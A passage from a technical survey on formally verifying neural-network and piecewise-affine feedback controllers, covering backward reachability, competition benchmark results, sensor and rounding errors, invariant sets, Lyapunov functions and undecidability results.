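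The reach and avoid parts of a reach-avoid specification need different backward sets. To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC computes an over-approximation of all states from which the loop *may* enter them within B steps. The proof succeeds if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set does not overlap this backward set. In the small loop, suppose the unsafe states are those outside [−3, 3] and the starting set is [−2, 2]. Only states beyond about ±2.79 can become unsafe within three steps. One forward step gives [−1.9, 1.9], which contains none of those states, so the loop is safe for four steps.

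To prove that the loop reaches the goal, FABRIC computes a backward set containing only states from which the loop must reach the goal, whatever the disturbances do. This set must therefore be an under-approximation, whereas the forward sets are over-approximations. If the last forward set lies inside the backward set, every run reaches the goal. This proves slightly more than the specification requires, because all the runs are then in the goal at the same step.

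Working backwards through a network is difficult because the region containing the earlier states is not known in advance. FABRIC begins with the plant's whole operating range. For each state variable, it solves two MILPs to find the smallest and largest values from which the next state can fall in the target set. These values bound a box. FABRIC then builds tighter enclosures of the plant and network over that box and solves the MILPs again, repeating until the box stops shrinking appreciably.

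Over five backward steps, this produced boxes more than 40 times smaller on the unicycle, and more than 2,900 times smaller on attitude control, than those from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. Part of the difference arose because HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time and so returned loose bounds.

To compute the under-approximation, FABRIC samples points from the box and simulates each one to see whether it reaches the target. It then fits the largest box it can among the successful points and uses a forward over-approximation to check that every state in the fitted box reaches the target. If the check fails, FABRIC tries again with a smaller box.

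Akinwande, Katz and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three benchmarks, each with controllers of three sizes. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, but FABRIC needs separate runs for reaching and avoiding. For the largest controllers, the times in seconds were:

| Benchmark | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
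| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was up to 7.6 times faster for a single property and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for both properties together, depending on the size of the controller. On the easy TORA problem, the backward steps took more time than they saved. On attitude control, FABRIC helped only with the avoid property, because certifying the under-approximation in six dimensions took so long. The user still has to choose F and B by hand.

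## What can these tools prove today, and what does a proof leave out?

In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues published the results of that year's verification competition. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, attempted up to 12 benchmarks on the same server. The table gives selected results, with times in seconds. It leaves out immrax, which assumes that the network acts continuously and so solves slightly different problems.

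| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

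The times do not include the work of finding good settings, such as how finely to split the starting set. Each team chose its own settings for each benchmark.

The tools performed very differently on the quadrotor problem. CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, and covering the full set would take 10¹² boxes of that size.

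Even the successful proofs cover only flights that start exactly level and without rotation, because the benchmark initially sets the other six variables to zero. A real quadrotor always has a slight tilt, so a proof for real flights would need to cover a range of starting values for those variables too.

Disproving a specification can be much faster than proving one. The airplane benchmark also has 12 state variables, and all three tools in the table disproved its specification in under seven seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods.

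All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that check networks in isolation can handle some much larger networks. The verdicts have hardly changed since the previous year, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described results on the same 12 benchmarks. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40.

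### Why frequent control steps make proofs harder

In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole and bring its position and the pole's angle to within 0.001 of their targets by the eighth second, then hold them there until the tenth. The control period is 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only when each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting set's original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for a problem that its results call "Balancing", which appears to be CartPole.

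Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this benchmark is hard because its control steps are frequent, even though a controller that reacts sooner usually performs better. Every step of the analysis can add some over-approximation, and a shorter period means more steps in the same number of seconds.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how the number of control steps per second affects verification of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They divided its possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which starting cells guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the runway. They could verify 90% of the cells with one control step per second, 76% with ten, and none with a hundred.

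The use of cells helps explain the collapse. If 128 cells span a runway 20 metres wide, each is about 16 centimetres across. At 5 metres per second and 10° off course, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than a centimetre in each time step of a hundredth of a second. But if the states in a cell move even slightly into the next one, the analysis has to treat that whole cell as reachable. The computed set can therefore spread by a cell per step, or 16 metres per second, although the aircraft drifts at less than 1 metre per second.

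ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this. Around each cell, they replaced the network with an affine formula plus a band of uncertainty wide enough to cover the difference between the two. CORA could then follow the aircraft's continuous motion for longer before returning to cells. The method verified 84% of the cells for a controller that acts continuously.

That figure depends on the bands containing the network's output, which the researchers could not fully prove. Two network verifiers gave no answer for around 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for one of them. They also found a few cells where the network left its band. Widening the bands by 10% reduced the verified share only slightly, to 83%.

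A controller that is already piecewise affine does not need such a band, so if the calculation is exact, frequent steps add error only when the plant is nonlinear.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Spacecraft docking has a linear plant, only four state variables and 40 control steps, yet no tool in the competition solved it. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification. The spacecraft's speed must satisfy

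speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. Speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of two squares, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. The verifier therefore has to bound the square roots as well, which adds further error.

The spacecraft can also start very close to the speed limit. The starting set allows positions from 70 to 106 metres and velocities from −0.28 to 0.28 metres per second along each axis, so the highest starting speed is 0.28 × √2, or about 0.396 metres per second. At the corner nearest the target, 99 metres away, the speed limit is about 0.403 metres per second, which leaves a margin of less than one centimetre per second.

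JuliaReach did prove the specification for starting velocities of up to half that size. The fastest starting speed is then 0.198, so the margin at the same corner is about 0.205, almost 28 times as large. The difficulty came from loose bounds on the motion as well as from the specification, since CORA's computed set grew rapidly over time while its simulated runs stayed stable.

Outside the competition, Kresse and colleagues have since certified docking from a larger starting region that includes the competition's. They used a different kind of learned controller and had to modify it first, so the original network remains unverified.

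### Time and the pilot's choices

Every verdict in the table applies to a mathematical model, and changing the model can change the verdict. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians. The controller must bring the angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller does this if it updates its action every 0.05 seconds.

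The immrax team found that the same network fails if it is assumed to update its action continuously. In one simulated run, the pendulum is still above 1 radian after half a second. The two results are compatible because they describe different closed loops. The first applies to a computer that updates every 0.05 seconds, while one that updates every millisecond would behave more like the second. In practice, a controller's period also fluctuates slightly, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note, and neither model allows for this.

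The plant's motion between updates is another source of error. To turn a continuous plant into a discrete one, the competition uses *forward Euler integration*, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Suppose a state starts at 1, grows at a rate equal to its own value and must stay below 2.65 for one second. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 seconds give 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, so the discrete model is safe, but the real state reaches about 2.72 and violates the limit.

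Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete plants of this kind, so its proofs do not automatically apply to the continuous ones. The difference also makes results hard to compare. CORA could not verify the quadrotor in their tests but verified it in the competition, where the plant was continuous.

A model must also include what the people using the system may do. In the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most advisories with any of three accelerations. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. The specification covers every choice the pilot could make, but the competition lets tools analyse a single fixed pilot strategy if they cannot handle all the choices efficiently.

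For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but falsified it when the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The full specification is therefore false, even though a results table also lists the same starting states as "verified". Even if the tools had verified the second strategy, the proof would be incomplete, because the choice that brings the aircraft closest now may not be the most dangerous over ten steps.

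Wrong assumptions about timing, plant dynamics or human choices undermine a proof about a piecewise-affine controller as much as one about a neural network controller, because all three are outside the controller.

### Sensor error

The proofs so far assume that the controller knows the state exactly. With a sensor error e, it acts on x + e instead of x. In the small loop, the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and the controller applies −x clipped to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the true state is 2 but the sensor reads 0.4, an error of −1.6, the controller applies −0.4 and the next state is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, on the edge of the safe set [−2, 2]. A larger error in the same direction would take the state outside the set. Checking the other states shows that errors of up to 1.6 in either direction are safe.

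This calculation stays exact for any piecewise-affine controller with a linear plant. With e as an extra variable, region i applies when Hᵢ(x + e) ≤ hᵢ, and the next state is Ax + BKᵢ(x + e) + Bcᵢ. Both are affine in x and e together, so the one-step check still needs only linear programs.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) introduces a method for nonlinear plants. The method places a grid over the state space and works backwards in time. For each grid point, it calculates how close the loop could come to the unsafe states if the sensor errors were as harmful as possible at every moment. If that distance is positive, the state is safe.

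To do this, the method must repeatedly find the most harmful error. It can find that error exactly if the controller has a simple formula or if a program can enumerate the controller's actions. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the possible actions, so the result may be too cautious.

They applied the exact version to a taxiing aircraft whose steering rule is a short formula. The rule uses a neural network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading, which come from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and asked how large the errors could be with the aircraft still staying safe for 20 seconds. The aircraft was safe from its starting state for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same rule was no longer safe, but rules with other gains were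 safe.

About one measured error in 300 was therefore too large for the proof to cover. The bounds also come from a finite set of simulated images, and real conditions could produce larger errors. An exact analysis of the steering rule does not reduce either risk.

In Lin and colleagues' other example, a lunar rover navigates with its headlights off, and the error in its estimated position grows with time. They compared a model predictive controller, stored on a grid, with a neural network that imitates it. The set of states that the method could not prove safe was larger for the network. They attribute this partly to imperfect imitation and partly to loose bounds on the network's output.

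They also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state for the original controller. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found, because random errors rarely push in the most harmful direction for a whole run.

The grid limits this method to small systems. At 100 points per dimension, it needs a million points for the rover's three state variables, but would need 10²⁴ for the quadrotor's 12.

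### Replacing the camera with a model

A single error bound describes a camera only crudely, because the errors depend on the scene. For more detail, researchers model the images themselves by training a second network, called a *perception surrogate*, that takes the state and generates an image the camera might record. The verifier then analyses the surrogate, the controller and the plant as one system, whose only inputs are the true state and a few variables for changes in appearance.

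*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* applies this to the camera-based emergency braking system for which earlier work had left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure combines simulation with forward and backward analysis. It decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of them spent on the previously undecided cells.

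However, the surrogate in that proof imitated the camera poorly. Its greyscale images scored 0.449 against held-out frames on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. It reproduced the average brightness of a scene but lost much of the structure.

The same work introduces a surrogate that produces more realistic images and whose variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting. Its colour images scored 0.823. After 550 hours of computation, the procedure had decided over 80% of the cells for this version and had not yet analysed most of the rest. The complete proof therefore covers only the less realistic images.

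The choice of image-processing network involves a similar trade-off. Replacing a small convolutional network with a much larger attention-based one cut the average error in estimated distance from 0.384 to 0.166 metres, but it also cut the number of cells the procedure could prove safe in ten hours from 120 to ten.

Both surrogates imitate images from a driving simulator. Neither is formally guaranteed to match what a real camera produces, so a car could still fail in a scene the surrogate cannot generate.

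A piecewise-affine controller still has this problem if it gets its state from a camera. The steering rule in the experiments of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues is a single linear formula, −0.74 times the estimated position minus 0.44 times the estimated heading. The network that produces those estimates is the part of the loop that is hard to verify. A simple controller makes the whole loop easier to verify only if sensors measure its inputs directly or someone can bound the estimation error.

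### Arithmetic on a real computer

Most proofs treat the controller as a function of real numbers, but computers round. They usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right can give 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Subtracting 2²⁴ from itself before adding 1 gives 1. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order in which the processor adds the terms, and parallel hardware may change that order between runs.

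Rounding can also remove properties that a proof relies on. For example, the activation function *SoftSign* never decreases in exact arithmetic as its input grows, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it can decrease when a program computes it in 32-bit arithmetic.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this guarantees only that their bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network's output can still fall outside those bounds. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had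 already used rounding errors to invalidate verifiers' guarantees.

Such networks are deliberate sabotage, which matters if a controller comes from an untrusted supplier. With an ordinary controller, the more common concern is whether the proof leaves room for small errors. The small loop has this room because it maps [−2, 2] into [−1.9, 1.9]. An error of up to 0.1 in the action therefore cannot push the state out of [−2, 2].

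*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives an example with no room for error. A robot at distance p from a wall chooses a forward speed v for a control period of length T. Its rule allows any v ≥ 0 for which p − Tv ≥ 0, so in exact arithmetic it never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only allowed speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot can keep creeping forward and cannot back up.

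If the robot can also reverse, the rule p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0 keeps it safe with any speed error up to δ. At the wall, for example, the robot must reverse at a speed of at least δ. Teuber and colleagues use conditions of this kind to verify networks with a stated error allowance, then generate code whose rounding error provably stays within that allowance. They had to modify a cruise-control rule that earlier work had proved safe in exact arithmetic, because they found that errors in its output could make it unsafe.

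Their method also extends to other types of controller, and piecewise-affine ones need it too. In *Robust explicit MPC design under finite precision arithmetic*, Suardi, Longo and colleagues identify two ways rounding affects an explicit MPC law: it can make the computer choose the wrong region, and it introduces an error when the computer evaluates the region's formula. With very low precision, the rounded regions can overlap or leave gaps, so a search through the list of regions may find two for a state, or none. A search tree avoids this because every state leads to exactly one entry, although it may be the wrong one.

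Choosing the wrong region usually has little effect in explicit MPC, because the control law is continuous and the neighbouring formula gives almost the same action near a shared boundary. The same error can have a large effect in a gain schedule that jumps at a threshold.

The explicit list also makes the total error easier to bound. *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis* (Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano, 2015) bounds the error in the action in terms of the number of bits used to store the law. Suardi and colleagues compare each exact region with each rounded region that overlaps it, and use linear programs to find the largest disturbance this causes to the plant. They then redesign the controller to tolerate that disturbance. The new controller has different rounding errors, so they repeat the process until the bound settles, typically in fewer than five rounds. For an inverted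 pendulum this worked with 8 bits after the binary point, but with fewer bits the errors were too large for any controller of this kind to satisfy the constraints.

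## Can a proof cover unlimited time?

The competition's cruise-control proof covers five seconds of driving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Calculating more steps does not meet this objection, because the proof would still cover only a limited time. Each extra step also takes computing time and usually adds some over-approximation.

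A step-by-step calculation can sometimes close on itself. If a new reachable set contains only states that already appeared at earlier steps, no later step can add anything, and the union of the sets so far is invariant. This need not happen, even in a safe loop. Suppose the small loop, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −x clipped to [−0.5, 0.5], starts in [1, 2]. Its exact reachable sets are

[0.7, 1.9], [0.34, 1.78], [0.068, 1.636], …

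The lower end keeps approaching zero without reaching it, so every step adds new states and the calculation never closes. The interval [0, 2], however, contains all the starts and maps onto [0, 1.9]. That single step proves that the state stays between 0 and 2 forever. (Exactness is a handicap here, because a program that rounded the lower end down to zero would have finished.)

A proof can also combine the two kinds of calculation. Silva and Silvestre calculated their spacecraft's motion for four steps and found that every run had by then entered a set they already knew to be invariant.

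### Testing a candidate set

The one-step check also tests for invariance if the candidate set S serves as both the starting set and the safe set. A polyhedron S with faces aⱼᵀx ≤ bⱼ is invariant exactly when, for every j,

the largest value of aⱼᵀg(x) over all x in S is at most bⱼ,

where g is the closed-loop map. For a listed loop, this takes one linear program per combination of face and region. A box in six dimensions has 12 faces, so a linear loop with the spacecraft controller's 11,854 regions would need at most 142,248 linear programs. At a millisecond each, that takes under three minutes and covers unlimited time.

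Finding a set that passes is harder. In the small loop, every interval [−a, a] with a up to 2.5 passes, and [−2.5, 2.5] is the largest bounded one because every run that starts outside it diverges. One way to find the largest set is to start with the safe set and repeatedly remove the states that leave the remaining set in one step. Starting from [−3, 3], this repeats the earlier backward calculation, whose thresholds approach 2.5 but never reach it. A program that ended only when the thresholds stopped changing would run forever, although [−2, 2] passes the test immediately.

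### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that falls at every step, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give the standard conditions for a continuous V on a region X around a resting point at zero:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in X;
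- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in X except zero.

If the level c is low enough that the set of states with V(x) ≤ c lies inside X, a run that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The set is therefore invariant. The conditions on V also imply that the run converges to zero, which invariance alone does not. In the small loop, V(x) = x² works for all x strictly between −2.5 and 2.5.

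With several state variables, the usual first attempt is a quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx. Piecewise-affine loops can be stable without having one. Take a loop that overcorrects on one side:

x⁺ = −0.5x if x ≥ 0, and x⁺ = −1.5x if x < 0.

A run starting at 1 goes to −0.5, 0.75 and −0.375, shrinking by a quarter every two steps. However, x² rises when the state moves from −0.5 to 0.75, so no function of the form px² decreases at every step. A *piecewise-quadratic* function V does, if it equals x² on the right and 3x² on the left. A step from the right takes V from x² to 0.75x², and a step from the left takes it from 3x² to 2.25x².

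In general, such a function has a matrix Pᵢ for each region, with Vᵢ(x) = (x, 1)ᵀPᵢ(x, 1). The appended 1 allows linear and constant terms. Besides V(0) = 0, the conditions are:

- Vᵢ(x) > 0 for every nonzero x in region i;
- Vⱼ(Mᵢx + dᵢ) < Vᵢ(x) for every nonzero x in region i whose next state lies in region j.

A standard technique, the S-procedure, turns these into conditions on matrices. A *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation, can then search for all the Pᵢ at once. The matrix conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the search may miss a function that exists. The search also needs a condition for each pair of regions the state can move between, and the small oscillator network, with 248 regions, could have up to 61,504 such pairs.

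Chen and colleagues search for a function without listing the regions. Their program picks a candidate that satisfies the conditions at a finite set of sample states, and a mixed-integer solver then searches the whole of X for a state that violates them. The unknown entries of P enter each condition linearly, so each violating state rules out a half-space of candidates. The program picks its next candidate from near the centre of those that remain. If the set of valid functions has nonzero volume in the space of candidates, the search finds one after finitely many rounds.

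### Questions no algorithm can settle

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. Problems about piecewise-affine loops over unlimited time can be undecidable because these loops can carry out any computation. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) demonstrate this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* with a ReLU controller and a plant that just sets the next state to the controller's output (x⁺ = u). The state holds the current line number of a computer program and the values of two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero.

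A few neurons can detect which line is current. For whole numbers k and ℓ,

ReLU(k − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(k − ℓ) + ReLU(k − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 if k = ℓ and 0 otherwise. With six hidden layers, the network can execute one program line per control step. The loop then reaches a state whose first number is the final line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every two-counter program. It is therefore undecidable whether a loop ever enters a given set, even from one known starting state. Writing the network out as a list of regions would not help, since the list describes the same function.

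Related results date back to 1990, when Cristopher Moore proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a given point reaches the origin under a piecewise-affine map of the plane (recounted in *Undecidable problems*, 2012). Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, found that basic questions about stability are undecidable or NP-hard for very simple systems, including some with two regions and one linear formula in each. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, then proved that no algorithm can always decide whether every run converges to zero when the map has two or more state variables and may jump at region boundaries. For continuous maps of one variable, like the small loop, the question is decidable.

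Stability is undecidable even for continuous piecewise-affine maps in three dimensions, and for loops of the form x⁺ = sat(Ax), where sat clips every coordinate to [−1, 1]. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved both results in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*.

Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extended this to model predictive control, with a horizon of only one step. The plant is x⁺ = 2Ax + u, the controller minimises |u|² + |x⁺|², and the next state must lie in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. Writing z for the next state, u equals z − 2Ax, and the cost is

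|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

Only the first term on the right depends on z, so the controller picks the point of the box closest to Ax, which is sat(Ax). An algorithm that decided stability for every such controller would also decide it for every saturated linear system. A separate construction shows that the problem is still undecidable when the number of states is fixed at three and the number of inputs at six.

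In Löfberg's example, the box is invariant by construction, so proving that the state stays inside it forever is trivial. Whether the state also converges to zero is undecidable. Safety can therefore be much easier to prove than stability for the same loop.

These results rule out a single procedure that always stops with the right answer, so a general tool must sometimes return "unknown" or run forever. They do not rule out a proof about a particular controller. Löfberg notes that designers can also build in stability by adding suitable constraints and costs at the end of the prediction horizon. If a loop is unsafe and the plant maps polyhedra to finite unions of polyhedra, an exact step-by-step calculation will reach the first violation after finitely many steps.

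### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a state can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. Mitio Nagumo proved that a closed convex set is invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point is inwards or along the boundary. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) reduces this condition to a check at finitely many points for a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with a ReLU controller.

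Their method splits each face of the set along the network's region boundaries. On each piece, the velocity is an affine function of the state, Mx + d. Every point of the piece is a weighted average of its corners, and the velocity there is the same weighted average of the corner velocities. If the velocity points inwards at all the corners, it does so everywhere on the piece. The test is

aᵀ(Mv + d) ≤ 0 at every corner v,

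where a is the outward direction of the face. If any corner fails, the set is not invariant, so the method always gives a definite answer. With the inequality reversed, it also proves that the state never enters an obstacle.

The check only has to cover regions that touch the boundary, which saves a lot of work. Jouret and colleagues timed it on a mobile robot that has to avoid two obstacles and on a chain of wagons joined by springs. All the networks in the table have two hidden layers.

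| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Regions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 32 | 125 | 28 |
| Robot | 2 | 128 | 477 | 307 |
| Robot | 2 | 512 | 1,835 | 4,541 |
| Wagons | 2 | 16 | 37 | 6 |
| Wagons | 4 | 16 | 253 | 62 |
| Wagons | 6 | 16 | 1,937 | 384 |
| Wagons | 8 | 16 | 8,120 | 1,629 |

For the robot, using 16 times as many neurons produced about 15 times as many regions. Adding state variables had a much greater effect. With the number of neurons fixed at 16, going from two state variables to eight multiplied the number of regions by about 220.

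The theorem assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. For example, a robot at position x on a line might set its velocity to u = −4x. In continuous time, the robot always moves toward zero, so the interval [−1, 1] is invariant. If it holds each action for one second, its next position is x − 4x = −3x, so a robot that starts at 1 moves to −3, outside the interval. A boundary check alone therefore doesn't prove invariance for a digital controller with a long control period.

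### Invariant sets with disturbances

For a digital controller, the test must cover the whole set, and a ReLU network usually has too many regions to list. *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2025) encodes the network and a piecewise-affine plant together as a mixed-integer program. Solving one such program for each face of a polyhedron shows whether the polyhedron is *robustly* invariant, meaning that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of it.

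To find an invariant set, the method starts with all the states that respect the limits. It computes a polyhedron containing every state reachable from the current set in one step, discards whatever lies outside the limits, and repeats this until the new polyhedron fits inside the current set. A second calculation then follows this set forward until it stops shrinking noticeably, which gives a smaller invariant set that every run enters after a known number of steps.

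Both calculations work one step at a time, computing each enclosure from the previous one. If one step needs programs with N binary variables, k steps need k rounds of programs of that size. An exact k-step calculation would need kN binary variables in each program, and its running time would grow exponentially with k in the worst case.

The search for the larger set can fail even if an invariant set exists within the limits. With the limits [−3, 3], the small loop's first enclosure is [−3.1, 3.1], and cutting it back to the limits gives [−3, 3] again. The search therefore stays at [−3, 3] and never finds the invariant set [−2.5, 2.5].

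Teichrib and Schulze Darup first tested the method on a plant with two state variables and four regions. The controller, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, had three layers of three neurons, each of which outputs the largest of three affine functions. Disturbances could change each coordinate by up to 0.15 per step. After one round, the search found an invariant box covering about 75% of the allowed states, and every run from that box enters a small set around zero within 51 steps. In simulation, some disturbances pushed the state into a different region of the plant, after which the runs diverged noticeably from the undisturbed one, and the proof covers these cases too.

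They also proved that the small set is stable, meaning that runs starting just outside it stay close to it. That proof relies on one set still fitting inside another after being enlarged by a factor of 1.0000009. Optimisation programs commonly accept errors of around one in a million, so the stability proof has almost no numerical margin. The larger box's invariance does not depend on that proof.

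Their second plant was nonlinear, with the term 0.025(x₁² + x₂²) added to both coordinates. They approximated it with a piecewise-affine plant of nine square regions and treated the error, at most 0.1186, as a disturbance. The search took 19 rounds, and every run from the resulting set reaches the small set within 20 steps. The guarantee also applies to the nonlinear plant because the disturbance covers the difference between the two plants.

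### Staying close to a controller with a proof

To prove a network safe, it may be enough to show that it behaves almost identically to a controller already known to be safe. The small loop stays in [−2, 2] despite errors of up to 0.1 in the action, because 1.9 + 0.1 = 2, whether the errors come from rounding or from replacing the controller. Any network whose output is within 0.1 of the clipped controller's everywhere on [−2, 2] therefore keeps that set invariant, whatever the network's size or activation function.

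This does not show that the state converges. If a network applies −0.4 at x = 2, where the clipped controller applies −0.5, its error is within the margin, but a state that starts at 2 stays there forever. If the error is at most 0.05, every run from [−2, 2] eventually stays within 0.07 of zero. To guarantee convergence to zero, the error must also shrink to zero fast enough as the state approaches zero.

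In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn compare a neural network controller with a baseline that uses a robust form of model predictive control. They calculate the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs exactly, using a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that encodes both, because sampling can only give a lower bound. If this difference is below the input disturbance that the baseline tolerates, the baseline's guarantees also hold for the network.

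The example is a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The baseline tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples of the baseline's actions, produced outputs that differed from the baseline's by at most 0.073. The network therefore satisfies the limits from every state where the baseline has a solution, and it brings the state into a small set around the target.

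A second network, which imitated a baseline with no built-in tolerance, differed from it by up to 0.24. Schwan and colleagues instead used the baseline's optimal cost as a Lyapunov function and verified directly that the network reduces this cost at every step. However, they could calculate only an outer bound on the set of starting states from which the network converges, so it may not converge from every state inside that bound.

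Earlier work had tried to prove convergence from the size of the error and its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the error changes with the state. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives such conditions and acknowledges that a network can behave well without meeting them. Schwan and colleagues compared these conditions with the direct check on a simple plant whose states are position and velocity. To prove convergence to the target, the earlier conditions required an error of at most 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.0436. None of the trained networks met them, and most had Lipschitz constants orders of magnitude too large. The direct check proved convergence even for some very small networks.

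*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) covers linear plants whose matrices can vary within known limits. At each step, the baseline controller multiplies a polyhedral measure of the state's distance from zero by at most λ < 1, and the network's error adds at most δ, so the distance eventually falls to about δ/(1 − λ) or less. This bound can be loose because a single λ has to cover the whole set. In the small loop, λ has to be 0.95 to cover all of [−2, 2], so with an error of 0.05 the formula guarantees only that the state ends up within about 1 of zero, although it actually ends up within 0.07.

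Methods that rely on an error margin need a baseline that has been proved stable and a network that copies it closely, so they cannot certify a network that performs better by acting very differently. Schwan and colleagues' direct check is less demanding because it works even if nobody has proved the baseline stable. However, the network must still reduce the baseline's optimal cost at every step. Computation is another limit, because in Schwan and colleagues' tests the time needed to find the largest error grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (2024) notes that methods based on reachable sets need no baseline.

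### Carrying a logical proof over to a network

A baseline prescribes one action in each state, but many are usually safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's VerSAILLE method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies all the permitted actions. An engineer proves once that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, so it also covers the motion between control updates. A network verifier then only has to check that the network stays within the envelope.

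A simplified cruise control shows how this works. Let p be the gap to the car in front, which drives at constant speed, and v the speed at which the gap is closing. The car can brake at up to B. The invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance:

p > v²/(2B).

The envelope permits an action if the invariant will still hold throughout the next control period. With B = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 10 metres. At a gap of 15 metres, coasting for one second would leave 5 metres, which is less than the stopping distance, so the envelope forbids it. Braking fully for that second would leave 7.5 metres and reduce the closing speed to 5 m/s. The car would then need only 2.5 metres to stop, so the envelope permits braking.

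The remaining check involves only the network, which must choose a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the invariant holds after every control period. This open-loop check is enough to prove the closed loop safe because the envelope already accounts for the plant.

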